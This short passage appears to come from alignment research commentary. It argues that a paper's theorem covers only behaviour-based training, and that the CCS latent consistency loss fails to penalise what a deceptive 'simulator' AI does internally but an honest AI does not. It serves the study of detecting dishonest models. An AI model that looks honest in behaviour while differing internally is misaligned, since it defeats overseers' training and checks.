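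The paper's abstract limits the claim to training methods that depend only on an AI's behaviour. A latent-level consistency loss also depends on activations, so it could in principle avoid the theorem. To do so, it would have to penalise something that the simulator does internally and an honest AI does not. The CCS loss does not meet this requirement.
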